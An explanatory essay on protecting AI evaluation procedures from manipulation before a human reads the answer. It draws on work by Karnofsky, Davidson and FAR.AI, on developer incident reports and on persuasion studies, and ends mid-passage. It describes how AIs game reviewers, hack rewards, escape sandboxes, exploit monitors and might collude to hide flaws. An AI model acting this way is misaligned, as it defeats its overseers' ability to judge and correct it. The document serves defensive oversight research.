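# Using AI assistants to protect an evaluation procedure from manipulation before a human reads the answer

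## How an answer can manipulate the procedure that judges it

When an AI writes a program or checks a document, somebody usually has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. An *evaluation procedure* is everything that turns the AI's answer into a verdict: the software, the instructions, the people and the scoring rule. Judging is harder when the answer comes from an *untrusted AI*, meaning one that may be trying to get a better verdict than its answer deserves. It can do this without anything like a plan, because training can leave an AI with a habit of producing whatever earns good verdicts. A *helper AI* is any other AI that people use to protect the procedure.

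Suppose a company wants to install a new calendar program on its employees' computers. An AI examines the program and writes a report which concludes that it is safe to install. A reviewer, who has no time to read the program's code herself, must accept or reject that report. The procedure runs in this order:

1. The company sets the task: examine the program, list the checks, and end with "safe" or "not safe".
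2. The AI produces its answer, the report.
3. The company's software delivers the answer by storing the file and showing it on a review page.
4. The reviewer reads it.
5. She clicks "accept" or "reject", and the software records her verdict.
6. Somebody uses the verdict. The company decides whether to install the program, and the AI's developer may also use the verdict to train the AI further.

The procedure's software receives the answer at step 3, before any person has looked at it. An AI agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write text, may interact with that software earlier, while still working on the task.

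### Three ways to get a bad report accepted

Suppose a review page counts a report as accepted if the reviewer doesn't respond within a day, and very long reports fail to load. A long enough report never appears on her screen, and the next morning the software lists it as accepted, even though nobody has persuaded her of anything. This is a *security loophole*, a technical weakness that lets an answer or an agent affect the verdict other than through its merits. Real tests of AI systems have contained loopholes too.

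Now suppose the page works properly, but the report opens by complimenting the reviewer's good sense, then mentions that forty colleagues are waiting for their calendars and that every other department approved within minutes. This is a *social exploit*, content that sways the human judge by flattery, pressure, threat or similar means, whether or not the answer is right. The same compliment could open a report on a dangerous program. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, calls this a symmetric persuasion technique because it works about as well for falsehoods as for truths. An asymmetric technique, such as telling the reviewer exactly which file to open to confirm a claim, works much better for truths because the file won't support a false claim.

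A third version of the report contains no flattery. It describes twenty-five checks. Twenty-four are easy, such as whether the program starts and whether the dates are right, and each gets a page of detail. The hard one is whether the program sends employees' data somewhere else, and it gets one confident sentence. The reviewer, already impressed, lets it pass. A *judgement lapse* is a predictable mistake by the judge or in the judging rules, such as failing to check a hard step. The fault may lie entirely in the rules. If they require her to accept any report with at least twenty completed checks, following them carefully will lead her to the wrong verdict.

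People who supervise AI agents make mistakes even when nothing is manipulating them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects the research on many such lapses. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). They take fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An untrusted AI that has learned about any of these tendencies, from training or from reading about people, could exploit them.

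The three kinds of manipulation can overlap. A huge report might crash the page or, if the page loads, exhaust the reader. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) puts the manipulation of human psychology and the exploitation of limited human understanding under one heading, separate from security holes. Splitting them is useful because they need different repairs. A programmer can permanently close a loophole, and an editor can delete a compliment from the report without losing anything of value. Deleting text can't fix the third report, because the one thin sentence about employees' data is part of the answer, so somebody has to point it out to the reader.

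### What a wrong verdict does

The obvious harm is a bad decision, such as the company installing a calendar program that leaks data. The same kind of harm can occur when the stakes are higher. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider the plan of having AI agents do much of the research on making future AI safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, and that developers could then unintentionally release a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). They argue this could happen even if the research agents aren't sabotaging anything, because much of the work is hard to judge.

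The other harm comes through training. Developers train many AI models by repeatedly scoring their answers. The score is called a *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In training with *human feedback*, the scores come from people's judgements, either directly or through a second model trained to predict them.

The algorithm has no access to the reviewer's reasons. If she accepts the report because of its opening compliment, the algorithm receives "accept" and makes similar reports with compliments more likely. Karnofsky gives a case close to the calendar program, in which an AI writes code that appears to work but also tampers with the environment around it to make its performance look better than it was. If the tampering raises the score, training strengthens the behaviour and may teach the AI more generally to look for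 exploits that supervisors won't notice.

Punishing every attempt that somebody catches does not solve the problem, because the attempts nobody notices go unpunished. Karnofsky points out that a developer who penalises bad behaviour and then trusts the AI once that behaviour stops may have trained it to avoid detection and wait. This is a large part of why the quality of the verdict matters so much, and why a few wrong verdicts in training could do more damage than the same number of wrong decisions about installing calendars, since a bad reward shifts the answers that come after it.

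Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this loop in which nobody has bad intentions. A tired overseer approves quickly if the explanation reads smoothly. The developer counts approvals as success and trains on them. The AI drifts towards confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer even less careful. They write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." Their position paper presents this as a potential loop, and they have not measured it in a training run. They support one link by citing research in which users preferred overly validating AI models to less validating ones and trusted them more.

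### Why the moment before reading matters

Dealing with manipulation after the reviewer has read the report seems unreliable. A company could ask her whether the report put pressure on her, or show her which passages were suspect, but she may not be able to tell that she was manipulated, and knowing may not undo the effect.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed those titles at the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, about what chance would give. When a chat AI was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any steering. When the AI was also instructed to hide its intent, fewer people picked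 a sponsored title (40.7%), and just 14.6% reported noticing steering. Those who did notice were mostly right about which books the AI had promoted, so the failure was in not suspecting any steering.

The researchers then told everyone what had happened and let them choose again between keeping the book and taking a dollar. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39% depending on the group, so most of those who had kept the book kept it again. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who now likes the look of a book has a good reason to keep it, however the recommendation came about.

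In a study of writing assistants, participants wrote about contested topics with an AI whose suggestions leaned one way, and their own attitudes moved in that direction. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most of them called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. In a second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and explained it to others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

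Results conflict on whether better warnings would work. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, briefing people in advance and showing a visible "Sponsored" label reduced the rate of sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports that when AI advice flattered the user, detailed labels changed what people thought of the AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One explanation it offers is that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

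By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants in which short warnings reduced how far an AI moved people's political views. A general warning worked about as well as a specific one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against manipulative design in AI conversations. Warnings during the conversation made participants less likely to comply, even though participants' awareness of the manipulation did not measurably increase. People who trusted AI more also complied more and reported less awareness, but the researchers measured trust only after the conversation, which may have affected it.

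Warnings are worth having, but a procedure can't reliably depend on the reader resisting what she reads. None of these participants was a trained reviewer with a checklist, and professionals may do better. Still, asking the reviewer whether she feels manipulated looks like a poor test, because shoppers whom the AI had steered mostly noticed nothing, and the people whom *AI Watchdog*'s warnings protected didn't notice much either.

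The remaining opportunity for protection is between steps 3 and 4, when the report has arrived but the reviewer hasn't opened it. Some protection at this point needs no AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the machine's, which guards against anchoring and leaves a record for later audits. Our reviewer could write down beforehand that she'll reject any report without evidence on where the data goes. She can't form a full opinion of the program this way, because she needs the report for that.

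### Searching in advance and screening each answer

Helper AIs can work at two different times. In *advance search*, they look for weaknesses in the procedure before anyone judges real answers. The company could give a helper AI a copy of the review page and a stack of invented reports, and instruct it to get a bad one accepted. It might find the rule about unanswered reports, which a programmer would then change. It might also find that reviewers skip the data check, and the company could then rewrite the instructions to require that check before anyone accepts a report. Davidson compares this to finding and patching holes in software, except that some of the weaknesses are in how people behave.

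A *sanitising AI* is a helper AI that reads an answer before the human does and passes, annotates, rewrites or blocks it. In the calendar report, it would cut the compliment and the mention of forty waiting colleagues, and add a note beside the sentence on employees' data saying that no evidence follows. A second human could do this too, but would then be exposed to any manipulation in the report. A company can start a fresh copy of the sanitising AI for every answer so that nothing carries over from the last one, though an answer may still fool the copy that reads it.

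The company pays for an advance search once, before the first real report comes in, however many reports follow. Davidson calls this a "one-time set-up cost" that a developer could pay ahead of time by making the work part of its normal routine, although experiments with human participants take a lot of calendar time. A sanitising AI uses computing on every answer, delays it, and risks a *false alarm*, in which a helper AI flags or blocks an honest answer. These drawbacks hardly matter for a firm that reviews ten reports a year, but they might for a chatbot that answers millions of people. For the chatbot, Davidson would use a *detector*, a narrow helper AI trained to recognise known manipulation techniques, which he expects to be cheap to run on each output.

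Calling the search "one-off" needs some qualification. New AI models may find new tricks, so Davidson wants developers to repeat the search with each generation. Human weaknesses are also harder to fix than flaws in a web page. A reviewer who understands flattery will probably still enjoy it, so for weaknesses of that kind the search mainly produces a list of things to look for in every later answer. In his plan, detectors then check answers against that list, so the two defences form one system.

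Each has blind spots that follow from its timing. Some deceptions depend on the details of one subject, such as a flaw in code written in an unfamiliar language, and Davidson concedes that nobody may be able to learn those ahead of time. Screening has trouble with what an AI leaves out. If the company's AI never mentions one supplier's strengths in hundreds of reports, no single report contains a sentence for the sanitising AI to remove. For that case, Davidson suggests collecting many answers and checking them statistically for a slant.

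## A developer's plan for finding holes in its own supervision

Karnofsky's 2022 essay gave an early full account of how a developer could use AIs to look for weaknesses in its own supervision. He imagines a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before a competitor is likely to release something similar. It trains its AI on human feedback across many kinds of task, so mistakes in its evaluation procedure affect what the AI learns.

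Magma can't make the world safe by waiting, because a less careful company might release a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of the scenario that ordinary training would produce an AI that tries to overpower humanity, though he says he doesn't mean to imply confidence in that. Much of his plan would also be useful under milder assumptions.

### Finding weaknesses before the AI uses them

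For Karnofsky, a vulnerability is anything that could help a misaligned AI deceive, manipulate or disempower its supervisors. Examples include security loopholes, the weaknesses of human judges, and hidden channels AIs could use to communicate with each other. Employees in key positions also count if they could be blackmailed or don't understand the risks.

He wants AIs to do much of the searching. Magma could ask an AI which exploits it would use if it were trying to take control, then patch those holes. Magma would also study symmetric persuasion techniques, and choose and train judges to resist them as far as possible. Warnings have had mixed results, however, so the training may achieve little. Magma can also give the AI less to do, for example by asking it for a readable guide to developing a new technology, which people and other AIs would then check, instead of asking it to develop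 and manufacture the technology itself.

Patching holes in supervision limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. It may also prevent attempts, because an AI that understands its situation might misbehave only when it sees an opportunity. Patching also improves training, since failed exploits earn no reward.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the claim about training. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments (scored tasks on which a model practises), choosing ones in which it knew a model could cheat. The resulting model was willing to do harm to get a high score. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. This is a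 good reason to fix loopholes before training starts. But all 80 environments in the experiment were flawed, so we can't tell from it how much harm a few flawed ones would do in a normal training run.

Karnofsky thinks preventing exploits could be enough for success if Magma keeps its AI-assisted defence stronger than its AIs' ability to attack. This condition is demanding because Magma is still exposed if a helper AI finds a hundred holes but misses one that the untrusted AI can find. Later work uses a related condition, *parity*, in which the defending AI is about as capable and well informed as the AI that wrote the answer.

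Karnofsky also describes a possible failure in which a very capable AI, asked for security improvements, always suggests changes that seem clearly good but open new holes for it to use. If AIs can do this easily, he doubts that any of his measures would save Magma. He therefore wants the company to increase capability in small steps and never have an untrusted AI that is vastly more powerful than the systems the company understands. He also wants it to start early because, although AIs might patch individual holes quickly, building a secure operating system could take much longer even with their help.

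### What developers have found in their own systems

Anthropic has published a detailed account of such a search. One of its earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat, and the company didn't detect this until late in training. Anthropic then expanded its tools from a handful of classifiers (programs that sort text or behaviour into categories) to an automated review of every training environment. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged over 10% of the environments in use, a large share given that it had been reviewing environments for some time. The problems ranged from scoring that a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work, and Anthropic put the flagged environments back only after fixing them.

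Two months earlier, Anthropic had noticed that a model in training was learning to write for its judge. The model left notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and collected a reward meant for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

The company also uses its models to probe its sandboxes for weaknesses, and asks outside testers to do the same before they run evaluations with reduced cyber safeguards. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and it has no internet access. This is very close to Karnofsky's suggestion, except that here the model looking for weaknesses is the one about to be tested.

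The search had a large gap in its coverage of evaluations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside tester's environment had an unintended internet connection, so the models didn't need to break out of it. Anthropic says its work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. In a later assessment of the incidents, it added that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for such misalignment, including a broken hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

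OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar surprise, in which limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and a monitor. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were all of low severity. Replaying old failures is a sensible way to check a repair, but it can't reveal weaknesses nobody has seen yet.

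After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and to red-team them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and outside checks are still limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, which is not independent of Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from the report alone, and that Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

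### Auditing a few answers very thoroughly

A search in advance won't find everything, so Karnofsky also wants Magma to audit a random sample of the work that has already passed its normal checks, with about 100 times the usual effort. If the company with the calendar program normally spends half an hour checking a report, an audit would take fifty hours. Magma would use its best human examiners, break the work into small pieces and give AI examiners far more computing power than the AI that did the work. It could also recheck answers from early in training once it has better helpers.

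Karnofsky thinks that if an audit finds a deceptive answer, Magma should rarely just penalise the AI and carry on. The ordinary procedure approved that answer, so it has probably approved others like it, and Magma needs better methods. He also suggests that some tools may be more useful for testing than for training. For example, if Magma trains an AI against a tool that examines the AI's internal state for signs of dishonesty, the AI may learn to disguise that state. The tool is more likely to reveal a problem in an AI that has never been trained against it.

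Auditing finished work has an advantage over staged tests because the AI has already acted. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may be better than researchers believe at recognising tests and understanding the monitoring around them. Developers are trying to make staged tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily one can tell transcripts of the company's AI-run audits from transcripts of real use.

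But random audits are poor at finding rare events. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a hundred random audits would have about a 1% chance of including one such episode, and Magma would need almost 7,000 for an even chance. Anthropic reportedly used summarising tools to go through several hundred thousand transcripts instead. A developer needs that kind of broad search, with little effort spent on each transcript, to find rare cheating. It can use the more laborious random audits to estimate how often its ordinary checks miss more common problems.

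### Why use several different helpers

AI helpers are cheap and fast, and Karnofsky points out that they may also "think like" the AI they supervise. Suppose the untrusted AI has learned that people overlook a certain arrangement of code, and uses it to hide the part of the calendar program that sends out employees' data. A helper with similar training might recognise the trick. It could do this without being better than humans at everything, as long as it shares the unusual ability that let the untrusted AI find the opportunity.

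A helper similar to the untrusted AI may also share its blind spots or its goals. Karnofsky suggests making the helpers differ from one another. Magma could instruct some to make the best case that another AI is being deceptive, and others to say whether it is. It could vary their size, withhold random facts from some, or train copies from different random starting points. It could also penalize some heavily for raising a false alarm, and others for missing a vulnerability that Magma had found in another way.

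These penalties would produce helpers whose warnings deserve different responses. Suppose ten of every thousand reports are dishonest. A cautious helper catches five of them and wrongly flags one honest report, so five of its six warnings are real. A jumpier helper catches nine but also flags 99 of the 990 honest reports, so only about one in twelve of its warnings is real. Magma could stop work on a single warning from the cautious helper. It can still use the jumpier one if that helper gives reasons a person can check, or it can run many such helpers and become more careful as more of them object.

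### Whether people can settle disagreements between AIs

A helper will eventually call an answer deceptive, and the untrusted AI will deny it. Some of these disputes are easy to settle. If the helper claims that a long report crashes the review page, somebody can load the report and check whether it does. But Karnofsky admits that most disputes might be too hard for people to follow, or that the AIs might win them with arguments that would persuade people whether or not they were true.

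Karnofsky replies that Magma could still act on warnings from its most reliable helpers, or on the number of warnings, without understanding the dispute. Being overwhelmed by such disputes would also be good evidence of serious misalignment. These seem like reasonable fallbacks, but they don't solve the problem, and he expects Magma to struggle if misleading arguments tend to beat valid ones.

People can misjudge warnings even when no AI is arguing with them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

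According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When a dispute is unresolved, the company loses some work instead of letting a possibly dangerous process continue, though the rule doesn't improve anyone's judgment. Such a rule is only practical if false alarms are fairly rare. The monitor that OpenAI described in July gives the user more discretion. It can pause a session, but the user can resume it after deciding that the alarm was false, and a tired user may do that too readily.

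### Whether the AIs might collude

In one of Karnofsky's examples, an AI proposes a plan that would cause humans to lose control. A *critic*, a helper AI that points out an answer's faults to the person judging it, notices the problem. It also notices that the AIs in charge afterwards could give it something in return for keeping quiet, perhaps a large reward. The two AIs might not need to communicate if both want AIs in general to receive as much reward as possible, because the critic's silence would help bring that about.

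Differences between helpers should make collusion harder. A critic that cares only about immediate reward has little reason to accept a promise of later reward, and one that wants power for itself gains little if some other AI takes over. Weaker critics may miss the offer to collude, though they may also miss the problem with the plan. Even colluding AIs would probably reveal some real holes if Magma rewarded them for it, while trying to hide the most important ones, so a long list of repaired holes wouldn't show that the worst ones are gone. The same is true of sandbox tests if the model probing the sandbox has a reason to keep an escape route secret.

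Karnofsky also argues that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile. Suppose an accepted report earns the AI one point, and the helpers catch one dishonest report in twenty. Dishonest reports then lose points on average only if the penalty is more than 19 points, because 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. But if the helpers also flag one honest report in twenty, a 19-point penalty would leave honest reports earning nothing on average too. If they flag only one honest report in a thousand, honest reports would earn about 0.98 points on average. So a small chance of detection can discourage deception, but only if the helpers flag honest reports much less often than dishonest ones and Magma sets the penalty correctly.

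Karnofsky calls it a major open question whether collusion would defeat his plan. Collusion may appear only when AIs become more capable, in which case years of success with weaker helpers would give Magma little reassurance.

### Whether the untrusted AI can exploit the helper

An honest AI helper can still be easy to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many plans for making AI safe rely on such helpers, which the AI they supervise could exploit. FAR.AI had earlier trained an AI to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attacker needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later attacker won 76% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions, far more than the two thousand or so that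 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

FAR.AI rated how likely this kind of exploitation is in several approaches to safety. It calls the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Main AI's ability to exploit the helper | Main AI's incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper trained on human judgements scores the main AI's answers | Medium | High | High |
| Helpers assist people in judging hard answers, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
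| The main AI learns by imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| The main AI learns to imitate a helper that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| A helper tests or inspects the main AI without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings depend heavily on whether the helper's verdict is used as a reward. If it is, training pushes the main AI towards whatever fools the helper. A helper that only searches a review page for loopholes is safer, but this advantage can shrink over repeated tests. A developer that has spent a great deal of money on an AI will be reluctant to abandon it after a failed test, and will probably adjust the training and test again. Each retry gives the AI another chance to pass by fooling the test.

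FAR.AI drew most of its evidence from games and image recognition, and it acknowledges that more advanced systems may be harder to fool. It gave a 20% chance that somebody would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, 45% that somebody would do so afterwards and 35% that nobody ever would. In coding experiments with language models, *Steering RL Training* also reports cases of a model learning to exploit flaws in the monitor meant to stop it from cheating. Penalising flagged answers reduced cheating more than screening them out, but when the monitors were inaccurate, the penalties also did more damage to the model's coding.

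FAR.AI's main reply is to design the system to keep working if a helper fails. The developer should isolate the main AI from its helpers wherever possible, and shouldn't train on the results of helpers that it needs only for testing. It should also use several helpers that work in very different ways, since one that the AI hasn't fooled can still raise a warning. Adding more helpers of the same kind would help less, because a trick that works on one AI often works on others. Anthropic seems to have had the same worry about training on a monitor's verdicts. When it put a new monitor into its training environments in 2026, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

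Some helpers have to provide rewards, so a developer can't isolate them completely. For these, FAR.AI suggests periodically returning the main AI to an earlier version and training it again with the improved helper. The helper then doesn't have to resist every trick the first time, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. Anthropic did something similar when it discarded three days of training because of the notes to "the reviewer", although it repaired the environments rather than a helper. Either way, somebody has to notice the trick before the developer can remove it by retraining.

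## Training an AI to mislead people in order to learn how it is done

Developers can't fix a weakness that nobody has noticed, and people often fail to notice when an AI has manipulated them. In May 2023, Davidson published a proposal to produce the manipulation on purpose. The developer trains one AI to mislead people about questions with known answers, studies how it succeeded, and builds detectors for the same behaviour before other AIs use it on anyone.

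### The persuader, the analyser and the detectors

The work runs in a cycle:

1. The developer collects true and false statements in about equal numbers, choosing ones that participants probably won't have met before.
2. An AI, the *persuader*, receives one of them at random and tries to convince a participant that it is true. It earns a reward if the participant agrees, so training strengthens whatever works, honest or not.
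3. After a hundred or so conversations, a second AI, the *analyser*, compares the arguments for false statements with those for true ones and describes the techniques that set them apart.
4. The developer trains detectors to recognise those techniques, and people check a random sample of the training examples.
5. The persuader goes back to work, but the participants now have the detectors' help. Familiar techniques earn less, and training favours new ones.
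6. The developer repeats the cycle until the persuader stops finding anything new, and starts again with the next generation of AI.

In the easy version, the statements come from subjects like science or history and the participants are paid online workers. This should reveal manipulation that works on most people, but it could miss tricks specific to one kind of work. Davidson thinks a harder version would be more useful. The company with the calendar program would take disputed claims from real reports, such as "the program sends no employee data outside the company", and investigate each until it was confident of the truth. The persuader would then argue for these claims to the company's own reviewers, ideally during their normal work and without any hint that deception was more likely than usual. This would also show which reviewers are hardest to fool, and the occasional dishonest report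 would give every reviewer a reason to keep checking.

The developer never deploys the persuader, because that would mean releasing an AI specially trained to manipulate people. A version without this training writes the real reports. The detectors have already seen techniques that this version has never practiced, which is why Davidson describes the detectors as "one step ahead". They lose this lead if the version writing the reports comes up with a technique that the persuader never found.

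The persuader also has to stay in a secure environment. Davidson expects AIs trained to avoid manipulation to be bad at blackmail, but he concedes that this offers no protection if the persuader is the AI that escapes. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 showed that such environments can fail.

Davidson wants the analyser to describe each technique clearly enough that a person, with time and some help from narrow AIs, can tell whether a text contains it. The person only needs to confirm the technique once someone points it out, not discover it. People can then spot-check the detectors' warnings and teach reviewers about the techniques that fool them most often. A clear description may also carry over to new subjects, because someone who has learned to recognise a kind of bad argument in history can look for it in a report on software. Davidson also considers detectors that rely on patterns no human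 understands. These might catch more, but people couldn't check whether they still worked on a new kind of task.

Detectors can use experiments as well as the text. Suppose an AI says it wrote some code in an unusual way to make the program faster, but a critic suspects it really meant to create a security hole. The developer can start a copy of the AI from just before it made the choice and alter the surrounding code so that the unusual method no longer creates a hole. If the copy now chooses another method, speed probably wasn't the reason. The developer can also give a second copy a version in which the method still creates a hole but is no faster. Choosing the method there would also be suspicious. To pass many such tests, an AI would have to follow a rule that happens to create holes now and then, instead of creating them whenever it sees an opportunity, which is much harder.

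### Why the persuader also has to tell the truth

Half of the persuader's statements are true, and its arguments for them are useful too. Davidson expects the cycle to separate symmetric techniques, such as the compliment in the calendar report, from asymmetric ones, such as naming the file that confirms a claim.

Suppose the persuader is arguing for a true claim and tells the participant which file to open. The detectors learn that pointers like this usually accompany true claims, so participants give them more weight, and the persuader is rewarded more for offering one whenever it can. Compliments become a warning sign in the same way. When the claim is false, the persuader's best option is to imitate good evidence, for example by naming a file that only seems to settle the question. The outcome then depends on whether the persuader gets better at imitation faster than the detectors get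 better at recognising it. Davidson leaves open which would improve faster.

Davidson would reward the persuader for each conversation separately, and his argument assumes that it aims only for the reward in the current one. An AI that planned further ahead might withhold good evidence even for true claims, so that the detectors never learned what good evidence looks like and later lies became easier.

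The developer could then train its ordinary AIs to prefer asymmetric techniques. For example, an honest report that names the right file is easier to judge than one that only sounds confident. But this makes the detectors part of the reward, so training pushes the AI towards whatever gets past them, as FAR.AI argued about helper AIs in general.

### What a detector's warning is worth

Honest answers also sometimes contain suspicious techniques, so a reviewer needs to know how strongly each one suggests deception. Davidson imagines a detector reporting that, in similar contexts, deceptive AIs used a technique three times as often as truthful ones. Such a report would not prove that the answer is deceptive.

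Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 reports are deceptive, and that the technique appears in 30% of the deceptive reports and 10% of the honest ones. The detector flags 30 deceptive reports and 90 honest ones, 120 in all, so a flag raises the probability of deception from 10% to 25%. Because the technique is three times as common in deceptive reports as in honest ones, a flag triples the odds of deception, from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9.

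The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. Half the statements in the persuader's training are false, so the same warning would raise the probability there from 50% to 75%, and a reviewer used to those odds would be much too suspicious at work. If only 1% of reports were deceptive, the warning would raise the probability to about 3%. If a report also contained a second technique with the same multiplier, and the two appeared independently, the company's figure would rise from 25% to 50%. The second technique adds less if the two usually appear together.

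A 25% warning is a good reason to look harder at a report but not to reject it, because three of every four flagged reports are honest. The reports without a flag still need scrutiny, because 70 of them, about 8%, are deceptive but don't use the technique. An untrusted AI that learns which techniques raise warnings will probably avoid them, which will lower the multiplier. Davidson sees some benefit even then, since the AI must either use a less effective technique or give up on manipulation.

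### Rewarding an AI for getting bad work accepted

Persuasion is a convenient starting point because the set-up is easy to build. In Davidson's more general version, the developer trains an AI to win a reward for bad work of any kind, and each success shows a weakness the developer can repair. The calendar company might reward an AI for every faulty report the company's reviewer accepts. Suppose she accepts one in which the data check covered only the first minute of the program's use. She didn't think to ask about the second minute, though nobody had flattered or hurried her. The analyser would identify the gap, and the company could change its checklist or train a detector to point out how long each test ran.

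Davidson applies the same idea to a more serious case, in which a coding AI secretly looks for new ways to deceive people and uses one to hide a back door in the server it runs on. Under his plan, the developer would already have trained a version of that AI to deceive people across many tasks, and a detector would recognise the trick, provided that version had also found it. The plan resembles Karnofsky's idea of asking an AI which exploits it would use, but here the AI has to make them work on real people, so the developer also learns which weaknesses matter in practice.

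### How persuasive AI already is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with very capable human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

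| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AIs therefore moved opinions by about 13 points in each comparison. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a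 charity. Compared with the control group, the average donation rose by 21 pence with the AI and by about 7 pence with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to suspect lying.

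A large number of claims is hard for a detector to use as a sign of deception. Making many claims appears to be a symmetric technique, since thorough honest reports do it too. If honest and deceptive reports contain equally many claims, a warning about their number has a multiplier of one, so it doesn't change the odds that a report is deceptive.

These experiments don't show how often an AI could get a trained reviewer to accept a falsehood. The participants were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and it wasn't their job to check anything. Among people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that doesn't help a reviewer who must accept or reject a report the same day. The models were also general-purpose ones following a prompt, and a model trained on the results of its own conversations might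 be more persuasive.

### Testing detectors and warnings

Several experiments from 2026 test parts of Davidson's plan, though none trains a persuader against improving detectors. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, built the detectors most like his. They recorded which of two options each of 15 AI models recommended to customers, then told the models to promote the other one. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, and the detectors had to recognise replies that used the customer's situation to push the option. They trained small detectors on replies from nine open models and tested them on replies from those models and six others.

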